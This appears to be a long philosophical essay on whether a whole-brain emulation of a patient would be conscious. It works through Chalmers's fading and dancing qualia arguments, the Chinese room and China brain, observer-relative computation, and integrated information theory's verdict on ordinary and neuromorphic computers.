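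Chalmers has the intuition that consciousness has no borderline cases, so a being either has experiences or doesn't. But "brain activity" is a vague term, so someone who identifies experience with brain activity has little reason to share that intuition. Animals also evolved gradually from single cells, which makes a sharp line between conscious and unconscious beings hard to believe in.

Rejecting holism is more promising, though Chalmers himself accepts it with some caveats. A common reason for rejecting it is the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory that activity confined to the back of the brain can be a visual experience even if the person cannot report it. But if that is so, healthy people can be out of touch with their own experience, and premise 5 fails for a different reason. Mogensen grants that someone might find a way to reject holism without this consequence.

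Chalmers's argument depends on showing that his opponents must accept something absurd about the middle of the series, and Mogensen has described a position that isn't obviously absurd. This reply weakens the fading argument more than the others do, at least for people who can accept holism, though none of this is evidence that silicon cannot be conscious.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument succeeds, Robot might be conscious and see blue where Chalmers sees red. The systems in between could then see intermediate shades, and none would be badly wrong about anything. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility.

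1. Suppose his silicon isomorph has a blue experience where he has a red one.
2. Divide the replacement into ten steps, each covering a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step makes a noticeable difference.
3. Take the two systems on either side of that step. For simplicity, let the first be Chalmers, and let the second, Bill, see blue. They differ only in one circuit, which is neural in Chalmers and silicon in Bill.
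4. Install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that puts either circuit in control.
5. Flip the switch while Chalmers looks at an apple. He is now physically like Bill in every way that matters, so his experience goes from red to blue. Keep flipping it and the colours dance before his eyes.
6. His functional organisation is the same in both positions, so he notices nothing, however closely he attends.
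7. That is extremely implausible, so the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

The same reasoning applies if the isomorph has no experience at all. In that case, the apple would change from vivid to faint and back. In 1995 Chalmers considered this the stronger of his two arguments, but he has since come to prefer the fading one.

He concedes that the argument doesn't rule out some small differences in experience. An isomorph's red could be very slightly darker, or colours might change only at the edge of vision where no one is paying attention. He thinks it would be strange if the laws of nature allowed only such small differences.

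Chalmers also answers people who distrust introspection by pointing out that the molecules in our neurons are constantly replaced while the neurons keep doing the same job. If a change of material could alter experience without our noticing, the colours we experience might be changing right now. But someone who thinks neurons are special can reply that they remain neurons throughout, so the property that matters never changes.

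*Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998) argues that Chalmers equivocates between a change of experience and an experience of change. It calls the subject CarboBob when the neural circuit is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob's experience is red and SiliBob's is blue, so the experience changes, but it doesn't follow that either of them experiences the change. Chalmers' argument requires that one of them does.

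They argue that neither could. To notice a change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of the red one. Recalling a colour probably reactivates some of the machinery used for seeing it, and that machinery is now silicon, so SiliBob would also remember the apple as blue. They add a variant in which the switch replaces the entire brain at once. The new silicon brain would be in the same physical state whether or not a carbon brain had preceded it, so it could hardly be aware that the apple used to look different.

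Chalmers partly foresaw this. He keeps the replaced part small because, if the switch exchanged half the brain, one might say that it created a new person, who unsurprisingly wouldn't notice any change. Replacing a small patch of visual cortex doesn't seem enough to create a new person. But the point about memory holds even if there is only one Bob. The functionalist can say that SiliBob is still badly mistaken, because he misremembers how the apple he was staring at looked a second ago. This is odd, but less odd than missing a change that happens in front of him, so the dancing argument is weaker.

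If the fading argument is the only one that holds, the patient can expect her upload to have experiences, but not necessarily experiences like hers. The sky might look different to the upload than it did to her, but the upload would describe it in the same words and would not remember it ever looking different.

### Whether anything else can do a neuron's job

Both arguments assume that functional isomorphs of neurons are possible. Rosa Cao doubts this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). Neurons do much more than fire or stay silent. They release nitric oxide, which spreads to other cells without passing through a synapse, and they respond to adenosine, a by-product of their own energy use. Cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons. Neurons also continually alter themselves, so the same input may have a different effect tomorrow.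 A replacement would have to do all this in the same space and at the same speed, and Cao suspects that only something very like a neuron could.

Cao's position differs from Block's, though the two are easy to confuse. Block thinks that biology contributes something to consciousness over and above its functions, as Pelczar explains in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. Cao thinks biology matters because it performs functions that nothing else can, and says explicitly that the doubt is compatible with organisational invariance.

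Chalmers's answer is therefore correct but limited. If no chip can do what a neuron does, then there are no silicon isomorphs and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. He also allows the surgeon to replace other cells if they turn out to matter. But the patient wants to know about a machine that somebody might build, and if Cao is right, the principle could be true without applying to that machine.

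A functionalist can reply that the chip only has to match the neuron in the details that affect what a person thinks or does. The exact diffusion of nitric oxide may not be one of them, in which case the chip can ignore it or imitate its average effect. Which details matter is an empirical question that the thought experiment can't settle.

Schwitzgebel doubts both assumptions of the replacement argument, that isomorphs are possible and that introspection is reliable. He prefers a different reason for believing that other materials can support consciousness. If thousands of alien species built cities and held long conversations, it would be a suspicious coincidence if ours were the only conscious one, just as it would be if we lived at the exact centre of the universe. This makes it less likely that only neurons can support consciousness. It gives less reason to think an upload would be conscious,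 since engineers copied the upload's intelligent behaviour from a human being.

### From chips to a program

The argument may work for a brain in which every neuron has its own chip, but the company plans to run a program on a general-purpose computer, where a processor updates numbers in memory and no component corresponds permanently to any one neuron.

Chalmers extends the argument from many chips to a single processor. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who follow the same rules. The tiny people then double up, with one doing the work of two and keeping a written record of each neuron's state, until a single worker maintains all the records. Chips can merge in the same way until one processor does everything. The patient behaves identically after every merger, so the question of what she experiences partway through arises again, and Chalmers gives the same answer. He attributes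 her experiences to the system of records, not to the worker or the processor. The worker only helps one record affect another.

This extension assumes that merging the chips preserves their causal organisation, which the original argument did not need to assume. When each neuron has a chip, one chip's output directly drives the next. After the mergers, a processor reads a number, calculates, and writes another number somewhere else. Chalmers counts this as the same causal organisation. People who think consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within the hardware will say that the mergers destroyed the patient's consciousness, and that the patient's unchanged behaviour is no evidence that they are wrong.

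The program also needs a workable level of description. *Is the mind a program?*, an essay on computational functionalism, sets two conditions for that level. It must be simple enough to run, which for any ordinary computer on Earth means leaving out atoms, molecules and most biophysics. It must also be causally closed, meaning that the brain's state at one time, as described at that level, is enough to predict its later states. If the program records only which neurons are firing, that pattern must determine the next one without any information about chemistry. Meeting the second condition can make the first harder to meet. If nitric oxide affects firing, the programmers have to include it, and the more chemistry they include, the harder the program is to run. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount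 of computation.

A smaller problem is that the company could run the finished program faster or slower than a brain. Chalmers admits that his switch can't compare circuits that run at different speeds, so his argument leaves open whether a change of speed could change the experience. He thinks it would be arbitrary if it did.

The argument concerns what the finished system is like, so the patient doesn't have to undergo gradual replacement for it to apply. If it succeeds, it also covers an upload that the company builds from a scan of her preserved brain, though whether that upload would be her is a separate question. The argument doesn't cover every program that talks as she did. The company might save money by training a language model on her letters and voicemails. Schwitzgebel's book manuscript *AI and Consciousness* would class this model as a mimic, because its makers chose its outputs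 for their resemblance to those of a conscious person. The model might still be conscious, but its fluency would not be evidence that it has what normally underlies such fluency.

Pelczar thinks internal organisation matters much less than this suggests. He adapts the dancing qualia argument to a brain whose visual cortex works like Blockhead, an imaginary machine that finds every response by looking it up in a vast set of spreadsheets. The lookup system sends the rest of the brain the same signals the cortex would, so by Chalmers's reasoning the person would not notice the switch. Pelczar concludes that only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters for consciousness. If he is right, the company needn't copy the patient's neurons, so long as its program responds to every possible input as her brain would have. Most functionalists don't believe that a lookup table could be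 conscious. If the dancing qualia argument supports Pelczar's conclusion as well as it supports Chalmers's, they have a reason to distrust the argument.

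## The Chinese room, the China brain and the difference between simulating and having a mind

Chalmers's replacement argument ends with the patient's experiences continuing in the records that a single worker keeps of her neurons. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had already used a very similar scenario to argue the opposite, that carrying out a program is never enough to produce a mind.

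### The Chinese room

Searle's immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers can tell that he didn't eat it, and Schank's program could also answer questions about such unstated details. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the claim that such a program literally understands the story and, more generally, that a machine with the right program has a mind.

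Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. He follows the rules to choose which characters to pass out in response to others, going only by their shapes. Without his knowledge, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions about it, and the characters he passes out the answers. With good enough rules and practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the story or even know that it is about hamburgers. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story either.

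The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The patient is asking about experience, which may not be the same thing as understanding. Searle later drew the same conclusion about consciousness, but according to the encyclopedia, the 1980 argument doesn't directly support it. The argument is easy to adapt to experience, though. Searle could work through the patient's emulation with pencil and paper while her simulated back hurts, and he would feel no back pain himself.

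Many critics accept that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese but deny that the conclusion follows. Their objection, known as the systems reply, is that he is only one part of a system, as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook, did all the calculations in his head and left the room, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. He also argues that the reply would attribute understanding to too many things. Digestion can be described as information processing, so by the same reasoning his stomach might understand something.

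But a mind could be in Searle's head without being Searle's. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking, in Chinese, how tall the speaker is and what they had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't be true of Searle and wouldn't come from his own beliefs or memories. Cole and Block both compare this to two people sharing one head. If Searle had memorised the patient's emulation and her daughter asked about the dog, he would give a fond and accurate answer about an animal he had never met. His having no memory of the dog would be no evidence that no other mind in his head remembered it.

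Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce a second mind that the person is unaware of. The idea is strange, but Searle's argument requires it to be impossible, and he hasn't shown that it is. But the systems reply gives no reason to think that there is a second mind, and Searle fairly complains that its supporters simply insist on one.

### The brain made of water pipes

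Another reply describes a case much closer to uploading. Schank's program worked with summaries of what usually happens in restaurants. Suppose a program instead simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. If this program doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see why the speaker does.

Searle first remarks that this is an odd proposal from a believer in strong AI, because the appeal of strong AI was that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. This objection may be awkward for some AI researchers, but it doesn't apply to whole brain emulation, whose supporters hope to copy a brain because nobody knows how it thinks.

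His main answer is a new version of the room, in which the man operates a huge set of water pipes with a connection for every synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When characters come in, he looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks the two together do, he replies that the man could again do the whole thing in his imagination. The program has copied the formal pattern of the firings, but not the causal powers by which, in Searle's view, a living brain produces a mind.

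The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle is now relying on different evidence. In the original room, he could consult his own mind and find that he didn't understand Chinese. The man at the valves only helps run the machinery, so his ignorance matters less, and Searle is left with a strong feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. Gottfried Leibniz had the same feeling about machines in general. In the *Monadology* he imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk into it as into a mill, and thought that a visitor would find only parts pushing one another. The trouble with this argument is that a visitor to an enlarged brain would find much the same.

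The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland illustrated the weakness of such feelings with a thought experiment about a luminous room. Someone waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and decides that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The waving does make electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. Our sense of what a trickle of water through billions of valves could amount to may be just as unreliable. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the original room understands nothing, because they thought it processes information in the wrong way, but they disagreed with him about systems that work as brains do. So one can consistently accept the Chinese room argument against Schank's program and still expect the upload to be conscious.

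Searle also discusses a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves like a human, which is more or less the patient's upload in its artificial body. He agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit the robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program was producing the behaviour, he thinks, we would change our minds and regard the robot as a clever dummy. The patient's daughter knows about the program from the start. But the program is a reason to deny the robot a mind only if programs can't produce minds, which the example was supposed to help establish.

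### A nation in place of a brain

In 1961 the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block used a similar idea to argue against functionalism, focusing on conscious experience from the start.

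Block begins by imagining a body that looks human but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights in the head show signals from the sense organs, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on a noticeboard shows the current state of the system. Each man carries out one line of a machine table, the kind of table Putnam had used to define mental states. One man's only job, for instance, is to press output button 191 and change the card to M if the card reads G and input light 17 comes on. The table describes some real person, so the body behaves as that person would.

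Block then replaces the little men with the population of China, about a billion people at the time. Each citizen has a two-way radio, satellites display the state card to the whole country, and the nation runs the artificial body for an hour. An hour is enough because a system's functional organisation depends on what it would do with other inputs as well as on what it actually does. If pain is a state in a machine table, then the nation is in pain whenever it is in that state. Few people can believe this. In what he calls the absent qualia argument, Block concludes that there is at least an initial doubt about whether there is anything it is like to be the nation, and therefore about whether pain is a machine-table state.

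He doesn't claim that the intuition proves much by itself. He concedes that intuitions about what has a mind are especially suspect, since a lump of quivering grey tissue is no more obviously capable of experience than a crowd of little men. But he replies that we know brains can have experiences, because we have both, and we know nothing comparable about nations. The nation's screams don't show that it feels pain either, since its organisers designed it to scream when the real person would, and that design is enough to explain the screams.

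One reason to distrust the intuition is the number of people involved. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, the Churchlands tried to show that an adequate model of a mind along Block's lines would need at least 10^30,000,000 little men. Figures like this come from giving every combination of states and inputs its own line in the table. A hundred million elements that can each be on or off have about that many combinations, whereas the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Block can reply that possibility in principle is enough for his argument. But people who imagine the example picture a crowded country, and their intuitions about that may be no guide to a system of the size required.

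Cole reverses the example. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows that it spends its time being doused with chemicals and squirting them at its neighbours. These neurons would be wrong to find it absurd that their joint activity could understand English.

In a less well-known example from the same paper, Block imagines a distant region of space where people smaller than our elementary particles fly tiny spaceships in formations that behave exactly like carbon and oxygen atoms. A human colonist who eats the local food is gradually made up of these ships. Block thinks the colonist would still think and feel pain, so having people as parts can't be what stops the nation from having a mind. He suggests that the parts contribute differently in the two cases, because the ships leave the colonist's neurons and psychology as they were, while the nation works nothing like either.

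If that diagnosis is right, the China brain is weaker evidence against the upload than against the machine-table functionalism of the 1970s. The patient's emulation preserves how her neurons affect one another, and it carries out whatever information processing her brain does. The philosopher Andy Clark similarly allows that qualia could be absent if the functional units are large, and thinks functionalists should describe the mind at the level of neural networks. But the server contains only numbers that describe synapses, so someone who thinks the physical workings of neurons matter can still class the upload with the China brain.

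### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, or a simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He adds that we couldn't get milk by simulating lactation or sugar by simulating photosynthesis. He sees no reason to expect a simulation of a mind to produce a real one, because simulating something doesn't duplicate it.

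The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci used the sugar example in a chapter published with Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* in a 2014 collection. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), he argued that simulated photosynthesis produces no sugar, however closely it models the real process, and that a simulated mind is likewise not a functional one. Like Cao, Pigliucci also questioned whether other materials could do a neuron's work, and he thought only experiments could settle the question.

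John Danaher, who reviewed the exchange for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reconstructs this part of the reply as an argument: a conscious upload is possible only if we know how to make a functional isomorph of a brain, and we don't know how, so a conscious upload isn't possible. Danaher agrees that we don't know which of the brain's mechanisms a copy would have to include. But the argument as reconstructed is too strong, because something can be possible even if nobody yet knows how to make it. Our ignorance does give the patient a good reason to doubt that this particular company knows how.

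Pigliucci (2013) also argues that the Church–Turing thesis does not show that the mind is a computation, although some people treat it as a mathematical proof of this. The thesis is that a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can do any calculation that a person could do by following mechanical rules. Pigliucci is right, because the thesis leaves open whether everything a brain does is a calculation of that sort. This matters little for Chalmers's argument, since he openly assumes that programs can match neurons.

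The usual answer to the sugar example is that a simulated calculation is still a real calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who debated Pigliucci, compared the mind to arithmetic for this reason. Disagreeable Me's *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) adds that the brain's purpose is to process information, whereas photosynthesis serves to make a substance. The brain releases many chemicals, but an electronic replacement that processed the same information would not need them. SelfAwarePatterns notes that brains evolved to move bodies, and that a simulated mind connected to the right machinery would cause real movements.

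None of this settles whether the upload's pain is real. Both sides already knew that a simulation can reproduce a calculation but not a storm. To apply either example to the mind, one must first decide which of the two consciousness resembles. Pigliucci takes it to be a biological process like photosynthesis, while Yudkowsky takes it to be more like a sum. Their examples illustrate these views but give them little support.

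Searle wouldn't accept the comparison with arithmetic. If someone types "2 plus 2" into a computer, it prints "4", but in his view the symbol means nothing to the computer. The people who built the machine and read its output supply the meaning, so a simulated sum is a real sum only because somebody treats it as one.

### One device, two logic gates

By 1992 Searle had extended this complaint from the meaning of a computation to the computation itself. He argued that even the identity of the symbols a machine is processing is not a physical fact about it. For example, a component on the company's server might have two input wires and one output wire, each at either a low or a high voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. An engineer can let either high or low voltage stand for 1.

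| Voltages of the two inputs | Voltage of the output | Read with high as 1 | Read with low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the component is an AND gate. If low voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same component is an OR gate. Nothing in the chip makes either reading the correct one. If the upload's headache depended on some step being an AND rather than an OR, an engineer's choice of convention would determine whether it had a headache, which is absurd.

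Putnam, who had helped to found functionalism, argued in 1988 that the problem was far worse because, with enough freedom in choosing labels, every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain basic type. A stone on a beach passes through slightly different physical states as it warms in the sun, and someone could afterwards label those states as the successive steps of any such program. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, the stone would have the experiences of the patient and of everyone else.

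Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, gives a recent version of the objection. He argues that voltages vary continuously, and a "mapmaker" has to divide them into a finite set of meaningful symbols before there is any computation. Somebody could read the same run of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as share prices. He thinks only a being that already has experiences can do this mapping, so computation presupposes consciousness and can't produce it. An artificial system might still be conscious, in his view, but only because of its physical make-up, never because of its program. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but he states that the paper doesn't reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

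### Computation without an observer

No choice of labels can turn the component in the table into an exclusive-or gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An exclusive-or gate gives one output for two of the four input combinations and the other output for the remaining two. In this component, one combination gives a different output from the other three, and this would remain true even if the engineer chose a different convention for each wire. The limit on relabelling is therefore a fact about the component itself.

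In June 2026, Ma and Kanai used facts of this sort to answer the objection in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They grant that observers choose the labels and that no experience could depend on those labels. But a transistor switches the same way whether or not an engineer calls a high voltage "1". They argue that if consciousness is computational, it depends on an organisation that the system has regardless of what anyone calls its states. They set two conditions for any such organisation.

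- **It must survive relabelling.** If one renames the system's variables and leaves its behaviour alone, the property must still be there. A triangle keeps its angles when somebody swaps the x and y axes. A coin's being "heads" is different, because nothing in the metal decides which side counts as heads.
- **It must consist of causes and effects that show up under intervention.** The system needs several variables that constrain one another, and changing one of them must alter the later course of the others in a characteristic way.

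The labelled stone fails the second condition. Its states happened to occur in an order that somebody could match to a program, but if someone interfered with the stone, it wouldn't go on to do what the program would have done. Chalmers answered Putnam similarly in 1996. A recording also fails, because altering one moment doesn't change what comes next, and so does a lookup table, because its entries don't influence one another. The spreadsheet-driven visual cortex that Pelczar would accept therefore isn't enough for Ma and Kanai, even though it sends the right signals to the rest of the brain. A thermostat's bimetallic strip responds reliably to heat, but it has only one variable, so that variable has no others to constrain.

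The patient's emulation seems to do well on this test. If a technician changed the stored voltage of one simulated neuron, the program would calculate different values for its neighbours, and a few simulated seconds later the upload might be using different words. The living brain would have responded the same way to the same change.

Lerchner's reply is that the technician chose which quantities to treat as variables and which changes to count as interventions, so a mapmaker was still involved. Ma and Kanai admit that a scientist must make these choices, but answer that such a choice, unlike a label, can turn out to be wrong, because its predictions about what an intervention will do may fail. This is a good answer to the claim that everything about a computation is arbitrary. It is less complete when several descriptions of one machine all predict its behaviour correctly, as descriptions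 in terms of transistors and of simulated neurons both would.

Ma and Kanai's two conditions are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and they don't claim to have shown that a computer can be conscious. A small artificial network that stores a few patterns and corrects errors in them meets both conditions, but Ma and Kanai don't think this makes it a plausible candidate for consciousness. They also accept that a simulation could have the right pattern of responses without the physical effects of the thing it simulates. Simulated chloroplasts, for example, make no glucose because that requires the actual chemistry. If consciousness requires the brain's chemistry, an upload wouldn't be conscious for the same reason, but if it depends on a coarser pattern of causes and effects, an upload might be.

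Even then, the pattern has to exist at the right level of detail, or grain, in the machine that runs the program. Ma and Kanai want the system's own causal structure, rather than a programmer's choice of variables, to determine that grain. They mention several measures that might do this but concede that different measures could select different grains in the same system. One measure, from integrated information theory, might select the server's transistors rather than the simulated neurons.

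## Integrated information theory and why the hardware might matter

Integrated information theory has its own rule for finding the right grain in a machine, and that rule counts against an upload on an ordinary computer being conscious. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004 and later developed it with Christof Koch and others. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, argue that trying to explain experience by starting from the brain will probably fail. They start from experience, list the features that every experience has, and work out what a physical system would need to have them.

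### From experience to causes and effects

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from the fact that experience exists and add five features that they think every experience must have. The table applies these features to the patient as she lies in bed with her aching back.

| Every experience is | In the patient's case | So its physical basis must |
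|---|---|---|
| intrinsic | The ache exists for her, whether or not a doctor knows about it | affect itself, not just things outside it |
| specific | It is this ache and not an itch | be in a state that picks out particular causes and effects |
| unitary | She doesn't see the left half of the room in one experience and the right half in another | have causes and effects as a whole that its separate parts lack |
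| definite | Her experience includes the ache but not her blood pressure | consist of one exact set of units |
| structured | The ache is in her back, and the window is beyond her feet | have parts whose causes and effects overlap in a matching pattern |

The last column lists only causes and effects because, in this theory, a thing exists physically if it can affect something and something can affect it. None of the requirements involves neurons or carbon, so none excludes silicon. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from the features to the requirements an inference to a good explanation. That step is open to dispute, since somebody could agree that experience is unitary without agreeing that the hardware must be unitary too.

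In the theory, an experience is the structure of causes and effects in a system that meets all five requirements. The structure's shape is what the experience is like, and its Φ is the amount of experience.

Φ measures how far a system's causal power over itself exceeds that of its parts. To calculate it, one finds the cut through the system that removes the least causal power and measures the loss. If a cut removes none, the parts do not form a single system.

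### Two units that copy each other

The full calculation is laborious even for a few units, but a simplified version is short. Suppose two switches, A and B, are each on or off and swap states at every tick. If all four combinations are equally likely at the start, the present combination determines which of four equally likely combinations comes next, and so provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information.

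Now cut the connection from A to B, so that a coin toss sets B. The present combination still fixes A's next state but carries no information about B's, so one of the two bits has gone. Cutting the connection from B to A does the same damage. The simplified score is the loss under the least damaging one-way cut:

simplified Φ = min(1 bit, 1 bit) = 1 bit

In a one-way chain, B copies A, but A ignores B and takes its state from a coin toss outside the system. The present combination now carries one bit about the next one, namely what B will be. Cutting the connection from A to B destroys that bit. But B never influenced A, so a cut in the other direction costs nothing:

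simplified Φ = min(1 bit, 0 bits) = 0 bits

Tononi and Koch use one-way cuts because they think every part of a conscious system must both influence the rest and respond to it. In the chain, nothing inside the system influences A. Any feed-forward network, in which signals run from input to output and never loop back, has the same problem and scores zero however large it is.

Information alone isn't enough either. Two copying pairs side by side carry 4 bits between them, but separating the pairs changes nothing, so the four switches together score zero while each pair keeps its score of 1. A weak connection between the pairs would lift the total slightly above zero. In such cases, under the theory's exclusion rule (the "definite" row of the table), only the highest-scoring of the overlapping candidates is conscious. In an example from Tononi and Koch, five small groups of units score 0.19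 each and the larger system they form scores 0.03, so by this rule each group has a faint experience and the larger system has none. Likewise, two people in conversation don't merge into a joint mind.

The measure that researchers use is more complicated. It applies to the system's current state, whereas the example averaged over all four states. It covers possible past states as well as future ones, and it uses a different measure of information. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that the measure also considers cuts into any number of parts, and every way of dividing matter into units and time into steps.

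It also has two stages. The first uses system integrated information, written φₛ, to find which sets of units count as wholes, called complexes. The score in the example is closest to φₛ. The second stage adds up the integrated information in everything the parts of each complex specify about one another to give Φ.

### Evidence from brains

The theory explains well why consciousness seems not to depend on the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. People who lose most of it slur their speech and walk unsteadily, but they don't complain that their experience has dimmed. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, like the copying pairs side by side, so its integrated information should be low.

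The theory also inspired a clinical measure, the perturbational complexity index. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response across the scalp. In awake people, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local or is much the same everywhere. Doctors have used the index to assess brain-injured patients who cannot communicate.

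Barrett and colleagues warn against reading too much into this success. The index does not measure Φ or even approximate it. They compare the index to gross domestic product, which gives some idea of a country's standard of living although no formula connects the two. They also think rival theories, including global workspace theory, can explain the same results.

### Why an ordinary computer fails

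The argument against the patient's upload goes as follows.

1. Only a physical system has causal power, so the analysis starts from the server's components, such as its transistors. The simulated neurons are not on the list.
2. For each component, one works out how its state affects the next states of the others.
3. One then searches for the sets of components, at any scale, that score highest.
4. Each transistor connects directly to only a few others, and much of the traffic in a computer passes through narrow channels. A cut there does little damage, so large sets score badly and the server breaks up into a great many tiny complexes.
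5. Each tiny complex has at most a trace of experience. None of them remembers the patient's children.

None of these steps involves the emulation's program. The program affects which transistors are on at a given moment but doesn't rewire them, so the server would have about as little integrated information running the patient's emulation as it would running payroll software. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* says the theory requires "physical, not merely functional, integration".

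Tononi and Koch compare consciousness to Searle's rainstorm rather than to a sum because they regard consciousness as a causal property of physical systems, like mass. Simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer. In 2015, however, they only suspected that a computer would break up into tiny complexes.

### Four units and the computer that simulates them

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), including Tononi and Koch, tested the suspicion in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They took a system of four on-off units and designed a 117-unit computer, small enough to analyse, to simulate it.

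*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the computer's design. Some of its units hold the simulated system's current state, and others hold that system's rules as a program. A selector combines the two to find the next state, and a clock determines when that state replaces the old one. The computer needs eight ticks for each tick of the original system, but it reproduces the original's sequence of states for as long as it runs.

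| | Original system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| The system as a whole | A single complex | Not a complex (φₛ = 0) |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for a system of its size | 6 or less in each complex |

According to the theory, the four units have a richer experience than any part of the machine that simulates them. The researchers then had the computer simulate a different four-unit system that followed another rule. The new system had a very different structure of causes and effects, but the computer's structure hardly changed. The computer still failed to match the original when they treated larger components as single units. Marshall and colleagues argue that extending the computer to simulate larger systems wouldn't help, because the design features that break it up would remain.

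One cause is the clock. In a typical computer, it drives the other components and none of them drives it, as with A in the one-way chain. Any set of components that includes such a clock can therefore be cut without loss. Leaving out the clock doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining signals still have to pass through a few shared components.

These results are calculated within the theory, so they give someone who doubts that consciousness is integrated causal power no reason to think the computer lacks anything needed for consciousness.

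### The same upload on a different machine

The argument concerns a computer's physical circuits, which engineers could build differently. A neuromorphic computer has electronic units that work in parallel and signal directly to one another, somewhat as neurons do. If the company ran the patient's emulation on a machine with a physical unit for each of her neurons and a physical connection for each synapse, there might no longer be a way to divide the machine with little loss of integrated information, and the theory might then count the upload as conscious. *AI and Consciousness* describes the theory as potentially more permissive about machine consciousness than global workspace theory, because engineers could fairly easily design systems with as much integrated information as they liked.

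Nobody has done the calculation for a neuromorphic machine that simulates something else. Marshall and colleagues propose to do it, but the absence of bottlenecks, which makes these machines promising, also makes them much harder to analyse. They expect the machine to have either almost no structure of its own, a rich structure that matches the simulated system, or a rich structure unrelated to it. In the last case, which would be the strangest for the patient, the machine would have vivid experiences unrelated to what the upload said about them.

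On this theory, uploading might be possible on one machine and impossible on another, even with the same scan and the same model of the patient's neurons. The patient would need to ask the company what hardware it planned to use. She would also want a promise that it would never move her to a cheaper server, because the move could end her consciousness without anyone noticing.

In the gradual replacement argument, the chips could keep the brain's causal structure until engineers merged them into one processor. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses variations on the replacement story to criticise the claim that conventional computers cannot be conscious, but does not reject integrated information theory outright.

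Supporters of the theory can answer that the exclusion rule, if true, would be the kind of law Chalmers said was unknown, one with a sudden jump in it. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone gradually weakened the fibres joining the two halves of a brain, at some point a tiny change would split one mind into two. A similar jump could end the patient's experience when engineers merged one more pair of chips.

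### A brain without loops

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and three colleagues argued that nobody can test theories of this kind. Their unfolding argument starts with a circuit that contains a loop, so that the result of each tick feeds into the next. An engineer can build a copy of the circuit for every tick and connect each copy to the next. Over ten ticks, ten copies give the same outputs as the original, whatever the inputs. But signals in the unfolded circuit only travel forward, so its integrated information is zero.

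In principle, one could unfold a whole brain in this way for a limited period. The unfolded brain would need vastly more units, but it would answer every question in the same words as the original. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people say and do, so no such experiment could show that the original was conscious and the unfolded version was not. According to SelfAwarePatterns' summary, *The unfolding argument* (2019), Doerig and colleagues conclude that integrated information theory is unscientific. Hanson and Walker raise a similar objection in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019).

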